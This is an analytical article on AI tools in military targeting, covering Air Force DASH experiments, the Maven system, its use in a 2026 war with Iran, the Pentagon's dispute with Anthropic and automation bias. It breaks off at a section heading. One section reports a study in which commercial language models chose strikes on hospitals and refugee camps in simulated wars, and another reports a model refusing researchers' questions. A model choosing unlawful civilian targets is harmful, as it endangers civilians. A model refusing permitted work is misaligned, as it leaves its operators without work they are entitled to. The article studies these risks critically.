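The attack must arrive before the window of vulnerability closes. An aircraft needs enough fuel for the trip and a weapon that can damage the target in the current weather. The expected civilian harm has to stay within the commander's limit, and staff also weigh the danger to the crew and the work the aircraft would leave undone. Captain Steven Mohan, an American air battle manager (an officer who directs aircraft during a fight), said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that in harder cases he may need two aircraft with different weapons, an intelligence aircraft and a data link,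 and that finding them all "is a very slow process".

### How software produces options

In an invented example, a launcher will probably stay put for another 12 minutes under low cloud. Staff have four ways to attack it:

| Option | Minutes to impact | Expected damage within limit | Works in cloud | Task left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A, large bomb | 6 | No | Yes | None |
| Aircraft B, infrared-guided missile | 8 | Yes | No | None |
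| Aircraft C, small satellite-guided bomb | 10 | Yes | Yes | Bombing a depot |
| Rocket battery | 11 | Yes | Yes | None |

Optimisation software treats some requirements as hard limits and removes every option that breaks one, which leaves aircraft C and the rocket battery. The software then ranks these two by a score that people have to design. Suppose the score is the number of minutes to impact plus a penalty for a lost task, and the lowest score wins. If planners value aircraft C's depot mission at three minutes, aircraft C scores 13 and the battery wins with 11. If they value it at half a minute, aircraft C wins with 10.5. The ranking therefore depends on the penalty, which is a judgement about military priorities that somebody made beforehand.

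If the program had no data about the cloud, it would rank aircraft B first, with a score of 8, and its calculation would be correct for the data it had.

Software helps more when there are many targets, because the best aircraft for one may also be the best for another. Staff could pair 20 targets with 20 aircraft in about 2.4 billion billion ways. Optimisation methods can find the best pairing, or a good one, without listing every possibility. These methods do not require machine learning, although a trained model might supply some inputs, such as a predicted flight time.

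Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes a plan in response to a description of the targets and forces. It can read orders written in ordinary language and explain its recommendation, which optimisation software can't do by itself. But it may write a plausible route for an aircraft without calculating the fuel needed. It may also send an aircraft beyond its range or use the same one twice, and describe the plan as confidently as a sound one. A separate program can check each plan's range, fuel and timing, but it catches only breaches of the limits developers have entered.

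### The DASH experiments

After the first Project Convergence trials, in the Arizona desert in 2020, U.S. Army officials said they had used software to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from about 20 minutes to about 20 seconds.

The U.S. Air Force has since run a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Programmers write tools on site while battle managers try them in simulated combat. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each of the 2025 events covered one. In May 2026 a larger event, MASH, combined three of them.

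| Event | Decision tested | Teams writing software | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What actions are possible, permissible and desirable | 4 companies, 1 military team | American, Canadian |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon system suits an identified target | 6 companies, 1 military team | American |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | What sequence of actions and supporting forces to use | 6 companies, 1 military team | American, Canadian, British |
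| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | 6 companies, 1 military team | American, including Space Force |
| DASH, July 2026 | Not stated | Companies, number not stated | American, led by a Space Force officer |

In DASH 1, the battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then worked through similar scenarios with the new software. According to the officer in charge, quoted in the Air Force press release *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), average decision time fell to a seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Because the run with the usual tools came first, some of the improvement in speed may have come from practice.

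**DASH 2** was the closest test of the matching task. The operators directed an air attack in 45-minute runs, and could also call on Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations. The software gave them a ranked list of weapon systems, often with reasons.

Officials have given very different figures for the software's speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times as fast as the operators. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. By Claude's figures, the software was 120 times as fast for the whole set, and Breaking Defense (2025) calculated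 that it was 400 times as fast per option. Ohlund also said the machines produced 30 times as many solutions, but Claude's figures give just over three times as many. Perhaps one counted everything produced in a run and the other counted the options for a single problem.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). An operator who spent ten seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to read one tool's output. The tools ranked their recommendations, so operators could start at the top, but the published results don't include how often the top-ranked option was usable.

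The U.S. Department of War said the software was as accurate as people. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said one correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. If a tool produces 6,000 solutions and 70 per cent are valid, 1,800 are invalid, or about 90 for each problem. Even if the tool has the same error rate as a human crew, it gives operators many more invalid options to reject because it produces more solutions.

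Claude was more cautious than the press release. He told The War Zone that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", citing its recommendation of an infrared-guided weapon for use in cloudy weather. He blamed the short preparation time and expected later versions to take such factors into account. Mohan also said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message, which he took as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better.

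In DASH 3, the teams had to plan a whole attack, such as a bomber's route together with its refuelling, intelligence support and protection from air defences. Operators from the Royal Canadian Air Force and Britain's Royal Air Force took turns alongside the Americans. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* reports that the operators included junior and experienced people. The experiments are unclassified, which makes it easier for allies to take part.

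*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, while the software took less than a minute. Of the people's plans, 48 per cent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent for the best tool. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from a language model. One American operator described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point.

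The 48 per cent is a surprisingly poor result for trained officers. One likely reason is that the scenario involved several services and, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, was "not typically covered in Air Force training". Operators in DASH 2 had also struggled with other services' weapons. The software may therefore be most useful for planning with unfamiliar forces, and its advantage may be smaller in crews' everyday work. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (2026) that the comparison had caveats.

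In MASH, a 2026 experiment, one company's tool proposed actions against a target, another's matched weapons to those actions, and a third's added the supporting forces. An Air Force captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking (a request to deal with a target or problem) and could do five or six in that time with the software. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission* (2026) and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) both quote him. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was still under way, so the captain's figures are one participant's impression.

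The impression is still useful because it includes the work people do. At that rate, a team with the software needs about ten minutes per tasking, even though the tools in DASH 3 produced plans in under a minute. People presumably spend the rest of the time reading, checking and choosing plans. When a launcher will leave in 12 minutes, the ten minutes per tasking matter more than the seconds reported in headlines.

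Linking tools also lets errors build up. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent and go uncorrected, about 73 per cent of the final plans will be right.

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* gives no figures for speed, number of options or validity at the July 2026 event. The scenarios included mid-run changes to the rules of engagement. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real command, but their answers are harder to score.

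### Gaps in the evidence

The scenarios were simulations, and the unit that hosts the experiments wrote the ones for July 2026. The DASH 3 simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Claude's example of a bad option, from two months earlier, involved a mistake caused by cloud. The test that produced the 97 per cent figure therefore gave the software little chance to repeat that mistake.

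The Air Force's public accounts don't include how many operators took part, how many plans they made or how much the results varied, so readers can't judge how precise the 48 per cent figure is. If the crews made 25 plans and 12 were valid, for example, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 66 per cent. The comparison also sets the best of seven teams' tools, at 97 per cent, against the human crews in general. Some of that tool's lead may be luck, because it was picked after the results were known. Testers could check by running it again on new scenarios, or they could compare the average tool with the average crew.

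Scoring is another weak point. For DASH 3, the Air Force did not say who judged whether a plan was valid, or whether the judges knew if a person or a machine had written it. In MASH, the operators who evaluated the tools also worked with the developers to improve them, which is sensible for developing software but makes their evaluations less independent.

In its tender for DASH 2, *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), the U.S. Air Force planned to measure how many decision opportunities the human-machine team would recognise or miss, and how confident operators would be in the software's solutions. The results it has published cover only speed, quantity and, loosely, accuracy.

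The published figures also include no estimate of civilian casualties in the simulations, so a tool that always chose the largest bomb could have scored well. DefenseScoop lists risk to civilians among the things a battle manager considers, and the tools in DASH 1 had to respect rules of engagement. But Ohlund lists only risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes as factors the DASH 3 software took into account, and "risk" might include harm to civilians or only danger to the crews.

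Nearly all these figures come from Air Force press releases or from officers who run the experiments and want them to continue. They may still be accurate, and Claude and Ohlund volunteered some of the problems. DefenseScoop's reporter also watched part of DASH 2. But the companies there stayed anonymous at the Air Force's request, so outsiders can't compare their tools or tell which ones used language models.

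### Why more options may not mean better decisions

A commander can carry out only one plan against a target at a time. If a crew offers three options, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being usable, the chance that at least one is usable is about 86 per cent. Another 300 options can raise that by at most 14 percentage points, and they help only if the crew can find the good ones in time. Many may also be nearly identical, since a program can produce a new "solution" by moving a flight path slightly.

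Extra options are valuable when they differ in important ways. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft when a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Similarly, software might find a smaller bomb on an aircraft nobody had considered, or show that waiting ten minutes would let a street empty. This is the best argument for such tools, and experimenters could test it by comparing the option finally chosen with the one the crew would have chosen alone. They would need to score both on expected civilian harm and the effect on other missions, as well as speed.

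A valid option may also be unlawful. A plan can have enough fuel, the right weapon and a safe route, and still cause excessive civilian harm. The legal assessment of the particular strike has to determine whether it would. Sometimes the right decision is not to attack, which a count of proposed attacks leaves out.

Nor can matching software correct a mistaken identification. In Kabul in 2021, every option would have been an attack on an aid worker's car.

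### A test of language models and civilian harm

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how often language models choose unlawful targets, which the DASH results don't show. The study used three commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

Each simulation was an air conflict between six imaginary countries, all controlled by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a menu of 30. Half of these actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, which serve both civilian and military purposes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, setting ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

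He counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets, and gave each type of target a fixed casualty value based on the average of three real attacks. The values range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The last two columns of the table below show the average value of the civilian and dual-use strikes early and late in the simulations.

| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Casualty value, turns 1–4 | Casualty value, turns 10–14 |
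|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All three models attacked civilian targets in some runs and chose more harmful strikes as the conflict went on. Llama 3.1 made significantly more civilian strikes than Gemini 2.5, but Drinkall found no significant difference between GPT-4o's count and either of theirs. The differences in dual-use strikes may be due to chance, and these strikes aren't necessarily unlawful. The region had no clear effect on the number of civilian strikes.

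Gemini 2.5 made about 27 civilian strikes in total, all in five of its 30 runs. For each model, the runs that included any civilian strike had roughly five on average. The models therefore differed mainly in how often they began to attack civilian targets, and much less in how many such attacks followed. Civilian strikes were also a small share of the possible actions. Six countries with three actions in each of 14 turns can take 252 actions, so even Llama's average of 3.47 civilian strikes is about 1.4 per cent of the maximum.

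This figure is more serious than it may sound because the menu labelled the targets plainly, so a model that chose "refugee camp" had not mistaken it for a barracks. In this setup, a simple rule removing the five civilian targets from the menu would have prevented every such strike, much as a no-strike list is meant to do. The rule would not prevent strikes on dual-use targets, each of which requires a judgement about military value and civilian harm.

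Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half the options on their menu were strikes, and that he had no human players for comparison. His casualty values also don't account for the time of day or how many people live nearby. The models played governments that selected their own targets, whereas matching software is given a target that staff have already validated. His results therefore apply more to language models that plan a campaign than to a tool that chooses between two aircraft.

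All three models are out of date, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were already a generation old when the study appeared. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, Google has announced Gemini 4, and Meta has moved from Llama to its Muse models. Newer models might choose more or fewer civilian targets, and military versions may behave differently from commercial ones. An armed force would need to repeat the test on the exact version it planned to use and after each update.

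## Targeting software in service with the United States and its allies

In 2018, most American targeting software stored information, passed it between offices or did calculations with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe these programs in their manual's appendix on automation and note that no single tool automated the whole targeting process.

The most important system was the Modernized Integrated Database. It held general intelligence on foreign installations, forces and equipment, as well as the target lists and the no-strike list, and continuously copied its contents between hundreds of sites. Analysts used a web service to compile an electronic folder on each target from this database and from image libraries. Another program used approved data on weapons and their accuracy to calculate which weapon and aircraft would meet the commander's aim with the smallest force. Others modelled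 indirect effects, such as the loss of fuel production after an attack on an electricity grid. Naval staff used another system for dynamic targeting, to coordinate urgent strikes with the other components.

The appendix describes no software that finds targets in images. People did that work, and staff also had to move the results from one program to the next. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the Army's firing process without newer software as manual, inefficient and error-prone, from collecting data to granting permission to fire.

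The Maven Smart System puts many of these jobs on one platform. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

### A launcher's path through Maven

Much about the system is secret, but public descriptions are detailed enough to follow an invented missile launcher through it.

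Maven first gathers data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, and shows friendly forces and known targets on a map. In Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), a researcher at CSIS, the Washington institute, calls it "essentially an overlay" because it combines information that other systems collect. This step alone made a large difference to the Army. Probasco explains that without Maven, the staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite images.

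Computer vision then scans the images and draws a box around the launcher. Users choose which algorithms to run and can turn them off. An analyst looks at the marked image and decides whether the object is worth pursuing.

If it is, the analyst nominates it as a target. Maven passes the nomination, with its image and location, to the people who handle it next. This is ordinary workflow software, like a program that sends an expense claim to a manager, but it can save a lot of time when the alternative is phone calls and separate databases.

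The system next compares the available weapons and offers the commander options. Newsmax mentions an online demonstration in which a Pentagon official said that Maven "magically" turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow. Public descriptions don't explain how Maven ranks the options, so it could use fixed rules, optimisation, a trained model or a mixture.

The request then goes up the chain of command for approval. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). After the strike, analysts can store their damage assessment in the same system.

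A language model can help at several of these stages by letting people ask the system questions in ordinary English. An officer might ask which launchers analysts have confirmed since dawn, without knowing how to search the database. In early 2026, Maven used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, for this.

| Stage | What Maven does | Type of software |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Combines images, reports and positions on a map | Databases and data integration |
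| Detection | Marks possible targets in images | Computer vision |
| Nomination | Sends the target's details to the next person | Workflow software |
| Pairing | Compares weapons and presents options | Method not public |
| Approval | Carries the request to the approving commander | Workflow software |
| Record | Stores damage assessments | Database |
| Questions at any stage | Answers in ordinary language | Language model |

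The distinction matters because these systems fail in different ways. Computer vision may wrongly mark a fuel lorry as a target. A database error may link a correctly detected object to an old description of the building next door. A language model may leave a relevant report out of its summary, and the officer reading it will have no sign that anything is missing. Turning off a poor detector would fix only the first of these errors.

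At a Palantir event in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated targeting with Maven and said the same work "literally took hours" when the project began. A demonstration can show how fast the software moves a target from one screen to the next, but the time a legal adviser or damage analyst needs depends on the target, and a prepared example may not raise difficult questions.

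### The exercises at the 18th Airborne Corps

The Army developed this version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, run by the 18th Airborne Corps. The exercises began with simple simulations and progressed to firing live rounds at practice targets. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, deciding which were lawful, ranking those and assigning them to firing units.

Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer, led the work at the Corps. He set goals for software companies in 90-day cycles and tested the results in the next exercise. At least 21 companies took part, and people Probasco interviewed put the number as high as 70. Sometimes two companies worked on the same task so the Corps could compare their approaches. Company engineers sat with soldiers during exercises and went with them on deployments abroad.

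The soldiers at first doubted that AI would be useful to artillery. They came to rely on the system more, but still turned off algorithms when they noticed a drop in accuracy. In one case, an algorithm performed worse after the weather changed, so they worked with the developers to improve it. A unit can do this only if its soldiers can recognise poor results, which is harder when a target appears once and is gone in 20 minutes.

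Army leaders hoped that Maven would eventually help firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. One commander handling all 1,000 would have 3.6 seconds for each. The goal therefore makes sense only if many people are allowed to decide, or if most of the decisions are quick rejections of obvious false alarms.

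### Twenty people against two thousand

Probasco also makes the best-known claim about Maven's efficiency. She writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

The two numbers are probably not counts of the same thing. The whole air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had 1,966 staff on the second day of the 2003 invasion, and the Air Force published no separate figure for the targeting cell. The figure of "more than two thousand" therefore seems to cover the whole centre, which also planned and directed the rest of the air war. The wording "benefitted from" fits this reading, since the cell could draw on the centre's intelligence analysts, planners and lawyers.

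The Corps's 20 people also relied on satellite images that others had collected, algorithms that companies had trained on hand-labelled images, and engineers who were on site to fix problems. Counting the people who did this work would raise the total considerably. A fair comparison would count either the two cells alone or the cells and everyone who supported them.

The study also does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets handled in a day, the time taken for each one, or something else. The 2003 cell directed 842 time-sensitive and dynamic missions, or about 28 a day if they were spread over the 30 days covered by the Air Force's figures. Processing 28 practice targets in a day would be much easier than directing 28 missions in a war, with aircraft running low on fuel and an enemy trying to hide.

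Accuracy is missing too. The 2003 cell was fast, but none of its 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders killed the intended person, and software that matched its speed could make the same mistakes.

Probasco studied how the military managed to build the system, and considered details of its operation unsuitable for publication. Her team interviewed members of the Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The interviewees knew the system well, but many had helped to build it. The study is good evidence that a small team with Maven could do work that once took many more people, but it can't show that the software made each person a hundred times as productive.

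### From experiment to standard equipment

According to Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir in May 2024 to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands. These commands are the headquarters that run American operations in a region or field. The contract was worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to $1.3 billion. Manson told Hendrix that every combatant command was using the system by 2026.

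On 9 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. This status gives a programme stable, long-term funding and makes it easier for all the services to adopt. Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's AI office and gave the Army responsibility for future contracts with Palantir. DefenseScoop called the timetable "aggressive" in an April headline (CSET, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). Eight days before the deadline, officials described Maven's expansion but did not announce that the change was complete.

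A Pentagon official said at a conference that the number of Maven Smart System users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, and credited the war with much of the demand (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Few of these users are likely to choose targets, because the system also serves other purposes, and the military is extending it to organisations such as the National Guard Bureau. The total therefore doesn't show how many strikes depend on the software.

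### The 2026 war with Iran

Stanley said at the same conference that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. That roughly agrees with an earlier CSIS finding, reported by Newsmax, that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

The strike totals don't show how much Maven contributed. In 2003, without it, the coalition struck nearly 19,900 aim points in Iraq in about 30 days, or roughly 660 a day. A high daily total was therefore possible before machine learning, given enough aircraft, bombs and staff. This doesn't mean the earlier campaign was faster, because one target can have several aim points and the two wars involved different forces. To measure Maven's effect, researchers would need to know how many people worked on the 13,000 targets and how long each target took. The Pentagon and Palantir declined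 to comment when asked in April about Maven's performance in the war.

Maven reportedly went from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day after the Pentagon added language models to it. These figures describe at most how many targets the system could process, because American forces struck far fewer than 1,000 on an average day. If so, even before the language models were added, Maven could process about three times as many targets as American forces were striking, and something else limited the campaign, perhaps aircraft, munitions or the time people needed for checks.

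None of these totals separates prepared targets from time-sensitive ones. Many of the targets were probably fixed sites that analysts had listed before the war, such as bases, depots and headquarters. Software can help staff update target folders and work through such a list faster, but an hour's delay seldom matters for fixed sites. The school in Minab seems to have been on such a list. Iran's mobile missile launchers were time-sensitive because staff had to find each one and attack it before it moved.

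In the 2003 war, the 842 time-sensitive and dynamic missions were equal to about 4 per cent of the aim points struck. If the same proportion of the 13,000 targets were urgent, that would be about 550. This is only a rough illustration, because missions and aim points are different units. The hunt for launchers may also have taken up more of the effort against Iran, so the urgent share could be several times higher. Without a breakdown, the 13,000 figure is not evidence that Maven made time-sensitive targeting faster or safer.

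American commanders have said that people, not the software, decide what to attack, which is consistent with how Maven passes requests to a person for approval. Their statements do not show how long the person looked at each target or how often anyone rejected one. At 342 targets a day, an officer who personally approved every strike and worked 24 hours a day would have about four minutes for each. In practice commanders delegate approval, and they may have approved many of the fixed targets long before the day of the attack.

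### NATO, Britain and other allies

In 2025 NATO bought its own version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. The software was meant to combine intelligence, help with planning and targeting, and speed up decisions. Allied forces now use it through NATO's command structure, according to Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim*, a Romanian report based on Politico Europe. A strike may still have to wait for national approval, however quickly the software delivers the request.

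Britain has taken a different approach with Project ASGARD, in which the British Army is linking sensors, software and weapons from several suppliers to find targets at longer range and strike them sooner. British troops tried an early version in Estonia in May 2025. The government plans to have a wider "digital targeting web" connecting all the British armed services by 2027, and ASGARD is meant to feed into it. Like Maven, ASGARD is a network of many tools, so a claim about its overall speed is little evidence of how reliable any one tool is.

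Poland signed one of the largest allied contracts on 27 November 2026, after three years of tests, talks and exercises. It will pay about $300 million over five years for Maven, which it will call Saturn, and will give every branch of its armed forces access, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. The Polish government wants the system for faster analysis, reconnaissance and targeting, and for logistics. Ukraine uses Maven and other Palantir software to help intercept Russian attack drones and plan strikes deep inside Russian-held or Russian territory, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*.

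Intercepting drones is urgent, but it avoids most of the legal difficulties of striking a vehicle in a town. An incoming attack drone has nobody on board, and its function is usually clear from its flight. Good results against drones would therefore be weak evidence that the same software is safe for choosing targets on the ground.

The main objection in Europe concerns dependence on an American supplier. Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said it would be "stupid and wrong" not to use Maven, and that he would have chosen a Polish supplier if one had offered comparable software. The Polish military will keep the servers, encryption keys and data, and Palantir will have no remote control of the system. Protesters in Warsaw had asked for an independent audit of the risks and a debate in parliament, but there was no public sign of either before the signing, according to VietNamNet's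 *Ba Lan đặt cược vào công nghệ AI chiến trường của Mỹ*.

Control of the servers protects Poland's data, but it wouldn't enable Polish engineers to rewrite the software or retrain every model if Palantir stopped supporting it. Poland is developing its own two systems, AIRON and NEFRYT, which could eventually replace Palantir's.

Other governments are more reluctant:

- The Dutch army wants a European alternative by 2028.
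- Denmark's armed forces have reportedly received orders to end talks on buying Maven.
- Spain reportedly plans to let a military intelligence contract with Palantir run out at the end of 2026.
- France and Germany agreed in July 2026 to study the possibility of developing their own defence software.

European companies are trying to fill the gap. Germany's Helsing offers Clarity, a platform for analysing military information, and France's Thales is discussing its HexaForce command software with several NATO members. Saab, the Swedish arms maker, agreed in June 2026 to buy a tenth of the French firm Comand AI. None of these products is publicly known to have been used on anything like Maven's scale.

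### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has also had a dispute about its dependence on a supplier, Anthropic. It began using Claude in March 2025 under Anthropic's policy for government customers, and signed a $200 million contract with the company that July. In September, it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which quotes the company's court filing.

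Neither side gave way, and in early March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to bar contractors from using the company's products on Pentagon work. The war with Iran was just starting, and Maven was still using Claude.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he accepted that the military, not a private company, must make operational decisions, and said the two limits concerned broad areas of use. The company says the Pentagon punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

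The Pentagon argued that a supplier's restrictions could put lives at risk if a model refused requests during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it cited in court an agency where the model had declined to answer researchers' questions, and a statement by Anthropic that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

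Neither of Anthropic's two limits appears to prevent staff from using Claude in Maven to search reports about a launcher, provided that people approve the strike. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether a supplier may set such limits at all. The Pentagon's concern is most serious when there is little time to strike, because staff may be unable to switch tools quickly enough if a model refuses a request. An outage or a wrong answer could cause the same delay, so a headquarters needs another way to do the work whichever company supplies the model.

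Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August 2026, a federal court in California struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. The judge also found that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, that law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority read it as requiring no hostile intent. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, but the majority still thought the risk was real because the company trains the model and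 its training methods could limit what the military can do with it. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. It also found that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures, but that this had not affected the outcome. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

The restrictions under the second law therefore remain in force despite Anthropic's victory in California, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The Pentagon had set itself a 30 September deadline to stop all use of Anthropic's products. In April, it named Google, OpenAI and xAI as possible suppliers of a replacement for Claude in Maven. A new model may summarise the same intelligence differently, and staff who have learned to spot Claude's mistakes may not recognise the new model's.

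Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign suppliers into one that could reach any government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse thought it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

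## Human approval under time pressure

American commanders say that people, not software, decide what to attack. Human approval protects civilians only if the person who approves a strike can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

To decide whether to approve a strike, an approver needs to know what staff think the target is and why, how old their evidence is, who is nearby, and how much harm the damage analyst expects. If software marked the target or ranked the weapons, the approver should also know how well it works in the present conditions and what information it lacked. The approver must also be free to refuse and have enough time to find reasons for refusing.

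In the invented launcher engagement, approval took 3 minutes, which is enough time to read a summary but hardly enough to replay the video or question the analyst who identified the vehicle.

### Too much trust and too little

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability justifies. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, means rejecting an algorithm in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm does better.

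*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) attributes two kinds of error to automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a fuel lorry that the software has labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, for example when a launcher drives past unnoticed.

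Checking a machine's output takes effort, which may seem wasted after weeks of correct results. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A better detector may therefore leave its users less able to catch its remaining mistakes. Time pressure and difficult tasks also make people more likely to accept the machine's answer.

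People often become averse to a system after seeing it fail, even if it is normally reliable. Those who are confident in their own skill are also more likely to reject good advice. The result can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

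### An early experiment with missile retargeting

Mary Cummings was among the first researchers to study automation bias in urgent targeting decisions, and published on it in 2004. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment for a new version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, which an operator could redirect in flight. The U.S. Navy wanted some of these missiles to circle until a target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that reveals its position only when it starts transmitting. A single strike might involve 128 missiles.

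The researchers divided the operator's work into two tasks. Finding the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead means applying rules, so they thought a computer should do it. Choosing the best of those missiles may depend on facts the computer doesn't have, such as an intelligence warning that another target will soon appear.

Sixty-four engineering students at the University of Virginia performed the second task after about an hour and a half of training and a qualifying quiz. Each student chose a missile twice from a printed table, once with the computer's ranked recommendations and once without. Fellow students timed them with stopwatches. For half of the students, extra intelligence information made the computer's top recommendation wrong.

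The students decided significantly faster with the recommendations, but not significantly more accurately. They gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right, a difference that would arise by chance about 2 times in 100. They didn't slow down when the recommendation conflicted with the intelligence, which suggests that the conflict prompted few of them to stop and check.

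This is modest evidence, since the participants were students who each made two choices on paper. The cases with wrong recommendations may also have been harder, because they required the students to consider an extra piece of intelligence. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their accuracy test doesn't establish cause and effect. They still dropped the rankings from the next prototype, which would list every usable missile and leave the choice to the operator.

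### The Patriot shootings of 2003

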